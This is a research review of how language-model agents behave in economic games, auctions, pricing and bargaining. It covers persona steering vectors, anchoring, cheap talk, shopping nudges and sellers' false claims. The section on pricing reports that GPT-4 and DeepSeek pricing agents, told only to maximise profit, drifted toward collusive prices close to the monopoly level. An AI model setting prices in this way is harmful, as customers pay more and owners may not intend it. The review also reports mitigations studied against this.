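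A high rate of splitting does not show that the models failed to adopt the selfish personas. Always stealing from a partner who retaliates earns 5 points once and then 1 point in each of the remaining 14 rounds, for a total of 19, while splitting throughout earns 45. A selfish player who worked this out would split in most rounds, at least until the last, just as an altruistic player would. Leon and colleagues acknowledge two other problems. GPT-4.1 mini, which played the opponent, had no set policy, so its behavior was not the same for every persona, and the Ministral models often announced their decision in the conversation before the choice.

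### When words and actions diverge

A persona can change a model's style without changing its decisions, so the text around a decision is a poor guide to whether the persona worked. In the auctions that Zhu and colleagues ran, the share of plans with words about risk rose from 29% to 99% under the risk-averse persona. Under the risk-seeking persona, the share with aggressive language rose from 6% to 66%, although three of the four models probably became more accurate. Dollar figures were far more reliable than tone. When a plan included one, it matched the bid almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 depending on the model.

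Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a sharper split by changing the model's internal state instead of its prompt. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Sun and Zhang had Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas, once with instructions to be altruistic and once with instructions not to be. They averaged the activations over each answer and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, a persona vector, is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to altruism. They then gave the model a game with no persona in the prompt and added a multiple of the vector at layer 20 of 28 while it wrote its answer:

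new activation = old activation + β × persona vector

In the dictator game, the model gave away $15 on average at β = 0 and $55 at β = 3. This counts as a change of goal and is consistent with altruism. Pushing in the opposite direction worked poorly, as the model began to give more again below β = −2. Selfishness may therefore not simply be the reverse of altruism inside the model.

They built a second vector for forgiveness and tested it in games where the other player had already betrayed the model. As β rose, GPT-4.1 mini, the grader, rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. In the trust game, a player sends money that triples on the way and hopes the other player will return some. The steered model wrote warmly about "rebuilding confidence" but sent only about $30, as a careful first step. Without steering, it wrote more about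 the gains from investing and sent more.

Sun and Zhang also tested whether ordinary prompts move the model's activations along the same vectors. An altruistic instruction moved them along the altruism vector, but a selfish instruction left them about where they were with no instruction. A persona prompt can therefore have a measurable effect inside the model, at least for this trait. The evidence comes from one small model from 2024 and a single grader, which also helped select the examples that defined the vectors.

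### Ordinary instructions and the price of goods

Most owners will write a few sentences about what they want rather than ask a model to play an activist or a gambler, and small differences in those sentences can change prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed this in a market with two competing sellers, each of which used a separate copy of GPT-4 to set its prices. In every period, each model set a price and was then shown both prices and its own sales and profit. The models could not communicate, and neither was given the formula for demand or told that its rival was a computer. Each wrote down plans and insights, which were included in its prompt for the next period.

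Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differ only in the last lines of the opening paragraph. Both tell the model to maximise long-run profit. The first repeats this and adds that the model should avoid anything that undermines profitability. The second encourages exploration, including risky or aggressive pricing, and mentions that pricing below a competitor can increase sales. Neither suggests colluding, punishing a rival or avoiding a price war.

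A seller can earn more in one period by undercutting its rival, but it can lose more over later periods if the rival retaliates. Production costs 1 per unit, and the competitive price, at which neither seller can gain in a single period by changing its own price, is about 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.93. Under the experiment's demand formula, each firm earns about 22 per period if both charge the competitive price and about 34 if both charge the monopoly price. A firm that cuts its price to 1.60 while its rival stays at 1.93 earns about 41 in that period, and the rival earns 17. The firm gains an extra 7 once, but if the rival retaliates and both prices fall to 1.47, each firm earns about 11 less in every later period than if both had stayed at 1.93.

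Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each text and measured prices over the last 50 periods. Both texts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices (p < 0.00001) and to profits close to the monopoly level. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a more capable model, at a high reasoning setting. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in first-price auctions, where bidders who collude keep their bids low at the seller's expense.

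The second text contains a fact about demand, but models with the first text already understood that a lower price can increase sales, so missing knowledge does not explain the difference. They wrote more in their plans about keeping prices up and avoiding price wars, and less about undercutting. To find out whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced a model's notes with warnings about price wars taken from other runs, and let it choose again. Prices rose substantially. Here a model's words affected its actions, perhaps because the notes became part of the next prompt.

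*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same two texts and another company's model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The first text again led to higher prices than the second (p = 0.00006), but prices were lower overall than with the earlier model. With the first text, 76% of 21 markets ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% of 21 with the second. Only one of the 42 markets went above the monopoly price, and the average price with the second text was below the competitive price.

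Unlike the bidding errors in second-price auctions, the higher price here is not a mistake, because the owners of both firms earn more at their customers' expense. A firm that tested several prompts and kept the most profitable one could end up with the first text without intending to collude. A regulator who read that text would find only an instruction to care about profit.

Garra also tested two ways to bring prices down. With a warning in the prompt, fewer markets had prices above the competitive level, but some still did. Charging the firms for the damages they could expect to pay if caught brought prices under the first text close to the competitive level, and the difference between the two texts was no longer significant.

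## Anchors in bidding and bargaining

Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen number on a later choice. Experimenters usually test for it by swapping a low number for a high one and keeping everything else the same. In an example from *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), the correct answer to a question is 27 days, and the prompt first mentions either 15 or 49.

Whether a number should affect a bid depends on where it comes from. An arbitrary number, such as a lot number, is irrelevant to a bidder who knows that the item is worth 40. A number in the rules, such as the top of the range of possible values or the lowest price the seller will accept, can matter in some auction formats. In bargaining, the opponent's opening offer may reveal their costs or how hard they intend to bargain. A model that responds to numbers in the rules or to an opening offer may therefore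 be reasoning well.

### Arbitrary numbers

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested how a decision model called Jev sentenced a shoplifter. Every prompt described the same case but first gave the sum of two tossed dice. Jev's average sentence changed with this irrelevant number, even though Jev had chosen the correct option in all 500 responses to each of nine trick questions with tempting wrong answers.

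Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measured the effect in newer models with 50 questions whose answers are known quantities. The model first saw a number that was 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. The prompt attributed the number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable source. Jhang scored the effect with an index:

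anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The index is 0 if a model's estimates don't change with the anchor, and 1 if they change in the same proportion as the anchor. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so an index of 0.5 means that estimates were 1.5 times as high after the high anchor as after the low one.

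When the numbers were random, Qwen3-8B, a small model running without step-by-step reasoning, had an anchoring index of 0.946. Its estimates were typically about 2.15 times as high after the high anchor. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, which corresponds to estimates about 3% higher. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced Qwen3-8B's index to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.197, so this method does not reliably reduce anchoring.

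Some of the resistance to anchors probably comes from models already knowing the answer. Jhang dropped its planned anchoring tests because GPT-6.1 Sol knew so many of the answers in a trial run. This makes the resistance less informative about uncertain estimates, but arguably more relevant to private-value auctions, where the prompt gives the bidder the item's exact value.

### Numbers in an auction's rules

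Zhu and colleagues' auction prompts state that values range from $0 to $49. The upper limit shouldn't affect bids in a second-price auction. It doesn't affect the first-price benchmark either, which is two thirds of value whether the range ends at $49 or $99. An experimenter could therefore test for anchoring by running auctions with both ranges and comparing the bids made at a value of $30.

A reserve price is the lowest price a seller will accept for an item. In a second-price auction, as *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) explains, the winner pays the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is higher. The reserve can change what the winner pays, but a bidder's best bid is still the item's value to them. Suppose a bidder with a value of 40 faces rival bids of 20 and 25. With a reserve of 30, the bidder should still bid 40, and pays 30 instead of 25. With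 a reserve of 45, the same bid fails to win, which is the right result because the item would cost more than it is worth to the bidder.

In a first-price auction, by contrast, a reserve should raise bids. Bidders with values below it drop out, and the rest know that nobody can win for less. With three bidders, evenly spread values and a reserve of r, the benchmark for a bidder whose value v is at least r becomes

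b = 2v/3 + r³/(3v²)

At a value of 40, the best bid rises from about 26.7 without a reserve to about 32.3 with a reserve of 30. An experimenter would be mistaken to call an increase of this size in a model's bid anchoring.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary a reserve price, a starting price or an irrelevant number shown to a language model bidding in an auction. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) and *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) both study reserve prices, but with the model as a seller who chooses the reserve for computerised buyers. The nearest evidence on bidders comes from Zhu and colleagues' loss frame, which repeated the top of the range, $49, as the bidder's starting money. If $49 had acted as an anchor, bids should have risen, but they did not. This is weak evidence because the frame also changed other words.

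Zhu and colleagues found bids that seem to come from a conspicuous number rather than the rules, which they call salient-number anchoring. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a value of $17, wrote "A good starting point is half my value" and bid $8.50, without giving a reason for choosing half. Unlike in the other cases, no outside number influenced the bid. The model applied a round fraction to its own value. Half is also the benchmark for a first-price auction with two bidders, so the bid may have come from a memorized rule that didn't apply.

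Plans like this belong to a larger group, 4,541 of the 14,073 second-price plans, that did not state an intention to bid at, above or just below value. Bids in this group averaged $4.84 below value, compared with $1.84 below for plans that stated an intention to bid below value. Gemma 3 27B wrote more than half of the plans in the group, and its bids averaged $6.05 too low, whereas bids from Claude 3.5 Haiku's 578 plans averaged 27 cents too high. These figures show which plans went with large errors, but they cannot show that a salient number caused the errors. The sorting is also rough. When another language model sorted a sample of plans into broad types, its labels matched the program's 64% of the time.

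A direct test would be easy to run. The experimenter could call the item "lot 12" in one prompt and "lot 48" in another, keep the value at 40, and divide the difference between the average bids by 36, the difference between the lot numbers. In a second-price auction, any result reliably above zero would be anchoring.

### When an opening offer is information

Suppose a buyer values an item at 70, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be 20 or 40. The seller names an opening price, then the buyer makes one final offer. An offer of 41 covers either cost and would earn the buyer 29. An offer of 21 would earn the buyer 49, but only a seller whose cost is 20 would accept it.

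Suppose also that high-cost sellers open at 60 four times out of five and at 50 otherwise, while low-cost sellers do the reverse. After an opening of 50, the chance that the cost is low is 80%, so an offer of 21 earns the buyer 39.2 on average, more than the 29 from offering 41. After an opening of 60, the chance is only 20%, so the same offer earns 9.8 on average and the buyer should offer 41. The buyer is therefore right to offer 20 more when the opening is 10 higher.

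The opening price is informative here only because sellers with different costs choose their opening prices differently. Low-cost sellers would do better by always opening at 60. If every seller did that, a buyer could learn nothing about cost from the opening price and would be wrong to respond to it. Whether a buyer's response is sensible or biased therefore depends on how the sellers chose their opening prices and what the buyer knows about those choices.

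### Sellers who open high on instruction

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, ran the most detailed experiment on high opening offers. They used 161 items from a dataset of online classified ads, each with a target price for the seller and a lower one for the buyer. Two models bargained over each item twice, with different personalities, which gave 322 negotiations per condition.

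In the baseline, the seller's prompt gave only its target price and told it to bargain for a higher price. In the anchoring condition, the prompt also explained the anchoring effect and told the seller to open above its target, without saying by how much. In a third condition, the buyer's prompt warned that the seller would do this and advised the buyer to focus on its own target, make a low counteroffer and ask the seller to justify the price.

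Takenami and colleagues scored the results as utility:

seller's utility = (price − seller's minimum) ÷ (seller's target − seller's minimum)

buyer's utility = (buyer's maximum − price) ÷ (buyer's maximum − buyer's target)

The seller's minimum is 30% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's target, and the buyer's maximum is 70% of the way. A seller who gets its target price has a utility of 1. The two utilities always add up to about 0.57, so whatever one side gains the other loses.

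| Model on both sides | Seller's utility, baseline | Seller opens high | Seller opens high and buyer is warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

All the differences between conditions are statistically significant for every model. For GPT-4o, the average price rose from 73% to 99% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. With a warning, it was still 94%. The buyers' utilities were negative in most of these cases, but this does not mean that they broke a spending limit, because the models never saw the maximum used in the formula. Their instructions allowed them to pay more than their target if the item was really good or came with other benefits.

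In one pair of negotiations over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. The GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150 in the baseline, but opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450 in the anchoring condition. The buyer offered $1,530 and then $1,900 both times, but in the anchoring condition the seller conceded more slowly and the buyer accepted a higher price. The seller also suggested that it might include some utilities and praised the apartment, which may also have affected the price.

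The experiment therefore shows that an instruction to open high is profitable for the seller, but not how much of the profit comes from anchoring. The instruction changed the seller's approach as well as its first number, and buyers without a warning could reasonably have taken a high opening as a sign of high costs. Warned buyers had less reason to do so, because they were told that the opening would exceed the seller's real target. After the warning, about 84% of the increase in the seller's utility remained for GPT-4o and about half for Qwen2.5. This is better evidence of a bias, although even the warned buyers were not told how far the seller had raised its opening.

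The buyers' reports would not have revealed the problem. After negotiating, each model filled in a 16-question survey on its satisfaction. Takenami and colleagues closely examined 50 pairs of GPT-4o negotiations, and in 32 of them the buyer reported more satisfaction after the high opening price, despite paying more. They suggest that the buyer counted the larger discount from the opening price as a success.

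### Reasoning and personality

To compare buyers, Takenami and colleagues defined susceptibility as the utility a buyer loses when the seller opens high:

Δu = u_b(price in the baseline) − u_b(price when the seller opens high)

They then replaced two of the buyers with reasoning models and kept the sellers the same. The table also gives the loss when the buyer had a warning.

| Buyer | Seller | Utility lost, no warning | Utility lost, with warning |
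|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.41 | about 0.20 |
| QwQ 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. The results for QwQ, which its developers built from Qwen2.5, support this. But o1 lost as much to anchoring as GPT-4o did unless the prompt told it what the seller was doing. o1 was a better bargainer overall, with a baseline utility of 0.21 against −0.04 for GPT-4o, so it still paid less than GPT-4o when the seller opened high. Susceptibility doesn't reflect this advantage because it measures only the change from the baseline.

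Results from later models weaken the case for relying on reasoning to reduce bias. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models management decisions with and without a bias built into the text, and varied how long the reasoning models could think. The reasoning versions of GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 were no less biased overall than the versions that answered directly. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring moved answers in the same direction as it does in people. Telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, which extra reasoning did not do. With only five scenarios, the reduction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

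Kraishan's test of longer reasoning was also limited by how much the models actually reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (word fragments) whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192. The decisions also involved no opponent, so the test does not show whether a current reasoning model would resist a seller who opens with a high price.

Personality made no detectable difference to how susceptible buyers were to anchors. Takenami and colleagues gave each buyer adjectives that set its level on five standard traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. Across six models, the 30 correlations between trait level and susceptibility ranged from −0.09 to 0.10, and none was significant. This is stronger evidence against a strong link than against a weak one, because each susceptibility score is the difference between two single negotiations and is therefore very noisy.

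### Openings and final prices that move together

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, looked for anchoring in models that had no instruction to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played 100 bargaining games against a copy of themselves, with the seller always making the first offer. In every game, the experimenters drew a new cost v_s for the seller, between 20 and 40, and a new value v_b for the buyer, between 60 and 80. They then converted each opening price and each final price p to a position between the two:

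normalised price = (p − v_s) ÷ (v_b − v_s)

The rank correlation between the normalised opening and final prices was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Ríos and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger reasoning has not removed anchoring. Anchoring remained when they changed the temperature, and Claude's correlation rose from 0.71 at temperature 0 to 0.90 at temperature 1.

The conversion can produce such a correlation by itself, because the same redrawn cost and value enter both normalised prices. Suppose a model opened at 50 and settled at 45 in every game. There would be no differences in final price for the opening to explain, but the normalised prices would still rise and fall together as the cost and value changed, with a correlation of about 0.96. If the final price were instead a random number between 40 and 50, the correlation would still be nearly 0.8, about the same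 as Claude's.

The models did something close to this. Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers with very different costs chose the same few opening prices, mostly 50 and other multiples of 5, a pattern they call semantic anchoring. If most openings were near 50, much of the variation in the normalised openings came from the cost and value, which weakens the case that openings determined final prices.

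Opening at the same price whatever the cost is not necessarily a mistake either. A seller who knew buyers' values were spread evenly from 60 to 80, and could make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, should ask for 60 at any cost between 20 and 40. A fixed opening also hides the seller's cost. Buyers can open at a fixed price too. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), small OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1 nano bargained by exchanging only prices, and every model buyer opened at $225,000, the lowest price at which a deal was possible.

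Comparing unconverted prices would avoid the problem with the formula, but opening and final prices could still be correlated because sellers with higher costs both open higher and hold out for more. Differences between buyers may similarly explain a result in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), where models including Gemini 3 Pro bargained over supply contracts. When buyers made the first offer, opening and final quantities had a correlation of 0.911. Buyers of different types opened differently, and a buyer with strong demand would ask for more and end up with more even if the first offer had no influence.

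A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. The experimenter would fix the cost at 30 and the value at 70, replace the seller's first message with one that asks for 50 or 60, chosen at random, and compare the raw final prices. The seller's later offers would have to follow a script, since a seller model might bargain harder after reading its own high opening. Telling half the buyers that the opening price was random would show how much of the effect comes from the number itself and how much from what buyers infer about the seller. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating models, already randomises how harsh the counterpart's first offer is. It hides this setting from the model, so the offer gives some information about the counterpart's limit without revealing it.

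### Openings set by the experimenter

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such an experiment because the researchers set the opening price themselves. Three Gemini models bargained for a camera that the seller first offered at $550 or $520. In a third version, the buyer made the first offer.

| Buyer | Average price, seller opens at $550 | Average price, seller opens at $520 | Average price, buyer opens |
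|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Raising the opening price by $30 raised the average final price by $12.50 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, $14.80 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and $5.40 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the buyer and seller always split the difference between their first offers, the increase would be $15, so the two larger effects need not mean that the buyers misjudged the camera's value. The buyers also did not know that the experimenters had chosen the opening price, and could have read a higher one as a sign of higher costs. Oh and colleagues report no measure of uncertainty for these averages, which matters most for the smallest increase, $5.40.

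Opening first helped two of the buyers but not Gemini 1.5 Flash, which paid about $10 more when it opened than when the seller opened at $520. A buyer gains from opening first only if it starts low and then holds its position, which some models struggle to do. In one negotiation, GPT-4o mini offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, then returned to $480. Training may help models bargain more consistently. In a transcript from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer with a budget of $56 had learned to open very low and raise its offers in small steps, and it paid $30 for an item that had cost the seller $23.24.

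Oh and colleagues report the comparison of opening prices only for the three older Gemini models, though they ran newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on other parts of their benchmark.

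## Messages from sellers and other interested parties

Besides setting an opening price, sellers can praise their goods to a buyer's model, quote experts or warn that stock is running out, and rivals may offer advice. A collector who knows what a print is worth to them should ignore all of this in a second-price auction, however much demand there is for the artist. A shopper choosing between two unfamiliar pairs of headphones has more reason to listen, because learning that 10,000 people bought one pair may provide the best available evidence of its quality. An experimenter who calls a model's response a bias therefore has to say what the buyer already knew and what the buyer wanted.

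### When a seller's word should count

Suppose a used laptop is equally likely to be sound or faulty. It is worth $100 to the buyer if sound and $20 if faulty. The seller knows which it is and asks $70. The laptop is worth $60 on average, so a buyer who knows nothing more should refuse. If the seller says it is sound, but nobody can check and lying carries no penalty, the buyer should still refuse, because the owner of a faulty laptop would say the same. If the marketplace checks every sale and fines lying sellers $80, the owner of a faulty laptop would lose money by claiming it is sound, so the buyer can believe the claim.

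Cheap talk is economists' term for messages that are free to send and impossible to check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still inform a listener whose interests partly agree with the speaker's. Suppose the quality of a painting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer wants the offer to equal the quality, while an adviser who knows the quality wants the offer to be 10 higher. If the buyer believed the adviser's figures, the adviser would add 10 to each one.

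The adviser can, however, credibly tell the buyer whether the quality is above or below 30. The buyer then offers 65 or 15, the middle of the range the adviser reports. At a quality of exactly 30, the adviser would like an offer of 40, which is equally far from both. The adviser therefore prefers 65 when the quality is higher and 15 when it is lower, and does best by telling the truth. If the adviser wanted the offer to be 25 or more above the quality, no message would be credible.

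Most sellers want a high price whatever the quality of their goods, so buyers should give little weight to their unsupported praise. Laws against false advertising, a reputation to protect or a platform that checks claims can make the praise more credible. Few prompts specify whether any of these apply.

### False and true advice about bidding

Advice on strategy is a clean test because it concerns neither the item nor its value to the bidder. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested such advice on GPT-4 models in a second-price auction in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, the early version of their paper that also tested currencies and languages. In one treatment they falsely told the bidders that the dominant strategy was to bid half their value, and in another they correctly told them that it was to bid their value.

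| Advice | Squared error from bids above value | Squared error from bids below value | Fit to the correct bid (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,213 | 78,652 | 0.48 |
| True | 2,665 | 5,521 | 0.95 |
| False | 169 | 141,137 | −0.83 |

R² is 1 when every bid equals the bidder's value, and it can fall below zero when bids fit the values badly. Judging from the figures, R² measures errors relative to the spread of the bids. Halving every bid also narrows that spread, so the raw errors are easier to compare. If each treatment had the same number of bids, the false advice raised the total squared error by 65% and the true advice cut it by 90%.

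If the models had obeyed completely and bid exactly half their value, their total squared error would have been about 185,000 over 225 bids, the number in the baseline, with values from 0 to 99. The observed total was about three quarters of this. That fits the bidding Shah and colleagues saw. Many models started at half their value, and some raised their bids in later rounds after seeing the results, but they never settled on the right strategy. Models given the true advice sometimes tested it by bidding slightly above or below value. All the prompts encouraged bidders to explore different strategies, including risky ones, so some of this variation followed instructions.

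The false advice appeared next to the rules, so a bidder had as much reason to trust it as the rules themselves. It might have less influence in a message from a rival, who is the most likely person to send it, since a seller wants higher bids. Some older models bid better after reading a helpful text saying that their bid didn't set the price, but this is less reassuring given that GPT-4 models evidently also followed a confident statement that was wrong. A model that can work out the dominant strategy for itself, as GPT-5 apparently can, is at least able to reject such advice.

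### When the message reveals the value

*InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) studied the opposite case, in which bidders know almost nothing until the auctioneer tells them. GPT-4o played ten bidders in a second-price auction, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The auctioneer knew every value. Depending on the treatment, it told a bidder their exact value, only whether they were in a high or low group, both their group and its average value, or nothing.

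GPT-4o always bid its exact value when it was given that value. When it had no information about its value, it estimated 0.5, the middle of the range, and bid that. Both bids are correct, because a bidder that is unsure of its value and cares only about average profit should bid the average of what the value might be.

Bidders who learned their group's average often took it as their own value. This is the best estimate for a bidder with no other information about its position in the group, though Yin describes it as anchoring. Some bidders in the high group then bid below their own estimates, and some in the low group bid above theirs, which were clearer mistakes. One bidder estimated its value at 0.7 but bid 0.66, the group average. Yin suggests that high-value bidders feared overpaying in a strong group, but that fear is no reason to bid less in a second-price auction.

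A seller can gain from a truthful message even when bidders respond sensibly. Suppose ten bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, the highest value is about 0.91 and the second highest about 0.82. If the top two bidders know their exact values, the winner pays about 0.82. If the seller tells them only the average of their two values, about 0.86, both bid that amount and the winner pays it. About half the time, the item then goes to the bidder who values it less. In Yin's simulations, revenue was also highest when the seller gave the top bidders an average instead of their exact values.

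### What a sales phrase is worth

Shoppers usually fall between these two cases, because they know the price and some specifications but not how good the product will turn out to be. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single sentence is worth to a model in this position. They showed the model two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price by up to 26%, and swapped the order of the products and the one with the sentence to cancel out other preferences. The price-equivalent of the sentence is the smallest increase at which the model chooses the product no more than half the time:

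price-equivalent = smallest g such that share choosing the product at a price increase of g ≤ ½

For GPT-4o, the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" had a price-equivalent of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 item. The table gives the price-equivalents, in per cent, of six sentences for headphones. The models in the table include Jev, the decision model whose prison sentences varied with a dice roll.

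| Model | Over 1,000 customers | Best-selling, over 10,000 | #1, over 100,000 | Audio experts recommend it | Only a few left | 9 out of 10 buyers keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 12.9 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.4 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0 or less | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku | 1.0 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
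| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 13.4 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jev | 0.0 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Most of these sentences would be useful information if true. Paying 13% more for headphones that 10,000 people chose may reflect a reasonable judgement about quality, and Buecheler and colleagues do not treat such a premium as proof of irrationality. GPT-4o's response also depended on what the sentence said. A recommendation from "audio experts" added only 1.9% to what it would pay for a coffee machine, while one from relevant experts added 21.6%.

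The last column, unlike the others, compares two wordings of the same fact. One product had the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other had "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". GPT-4o would pay 22% more for the first, which violates invariance. Llama 3.3 70B and Jev did not violate it. GPT-4o is not sensitive to every restatement, since it did not respond differently when Buecheler and colleagues turned a percentage into a fraction or put a rating on another scale.

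Experiments that only count choices at equal prices can rank messages wrongly, because a tiny advantage can decide nearly every choice between otherwise identical products. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time and the one with the "keep it" sentence 72% of the time, yet the stock message was worth 1.6% and the "keep it" sentence 22.3%.

Price-equivalents are also hard to compare between models because, in a simple model of choice, a price-equivalent is the sentence's effect on the buyer's choice divided by the buyer's sensitivity to price. Claude Sonnet favored products recommended by experts at equal prices but switched to the alternative for a small saving. At the other extreme, Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some recommended products at more than double the price, mostly because it ignores prices. It chose the more expensive of two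 identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more.

The exact wording matters too. Buecheler and colleagues had a language model write twelve truthful versions of one product description, and GPT-4o's price-equivalents ranged from 2.3% to 8.0% across them. They measured this on a single pair of products.

### Nudges in online shops

A nudge steers a choice by changing how the options appear, without removing any of them or changing their cost much. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested nudges on 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. In each trial, a model browsed two product pages in a simulated shop and put one product in its basket. The researchers placed one of ten short sentences under one product's title and measured how many percentage points this added to the chance that the model chose that product.

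| Buyer | Products with different prices and ratings | Products with equal prices and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| People | 9.9 | Not tested |

GPT-5's results show why the two columns differ. When ratings differed, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 62 points, so the sentence had little effect. The sentence served as a tiebreaker when the products were otherwise identical. The 53-point effect is therefore less worrying than it looks, since a buyer loses little if a slogan sways the choice between equally good products.

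The researchers conclude that models are consistently more susceptible than people, but their figures for these sentences are less clear-cut. The human results come from 30 people who each made 50 choices between unequal products, so the fair comparison is with the first column. There, eight of the 17 models responded more strongly than people did and nine less strongly. Other parts of the comparison do support the researchers' conclusion, because many models followed ratings far more closely than people did.

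The ten sentences also mixed persuasion with real benefits. The most effective one was a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick, which is evidence of quality if true. The second most effective, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", halves the price per item for anyone who wants two. Free shipping and a ban on returns also change what the buyer gets. The average effect of all ten therefore doesn't measure bias.

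Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested whether reasoning makes agents less susceptible to nudges. They had 3,600 agents choose between two products in each of six categories in a simulated grocery shop. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company, with reasoning either off or set high. Some saw one product already selected. Others were told that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so agents that ignored the nudge would pick the promoted product half the time.

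| Nudge | Chose the promoted product, no reasoning | Chose it, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | about 50% |
| Already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues interpret this as reasoning moving the weakness from one cue to another. A more favourable reading is that reasoning made the agents rely more on evidence. A satisfaction rate is better evidence of quality than a ticked box, so an agent buying for a stranger with no stated tastes has good reason to follow it. The clearest improvement was in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction rate more often with reasoning, going from 91% to 99%.

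The source of a recommendation should also matter. A "sponsored" label shows that someone paid for the position, while an endorsement from the platform may put the platform's reputation at risk. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that Allouah and colleagues found shopping agents respond differently to the two.

### False claims and slanted reviews

Real sellers can also lie, which is a harder case than truthful slogans. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, models could search for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchange messages with it and pay. Some businesses lied in their descriptions, inventing awards, crowds of satisfied customers, or cases of food poisoning at nearby competitors.

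The researchers defined the customer's interests exactly, so letting most of these claims influence the model counts as a mistake. A purchase was worth a fixed amount if it included every item and amenity the customer requested, and nothing otherwise. The customer's gain was this value minus the price. The model was told to meet all the requirements at the lowest price, so an award from a restaurant guide is irrelevant, even if the restaurant really won it. The food-poisoning stories are a harder case, because they would matter to a real customer but aren't part of the formula.

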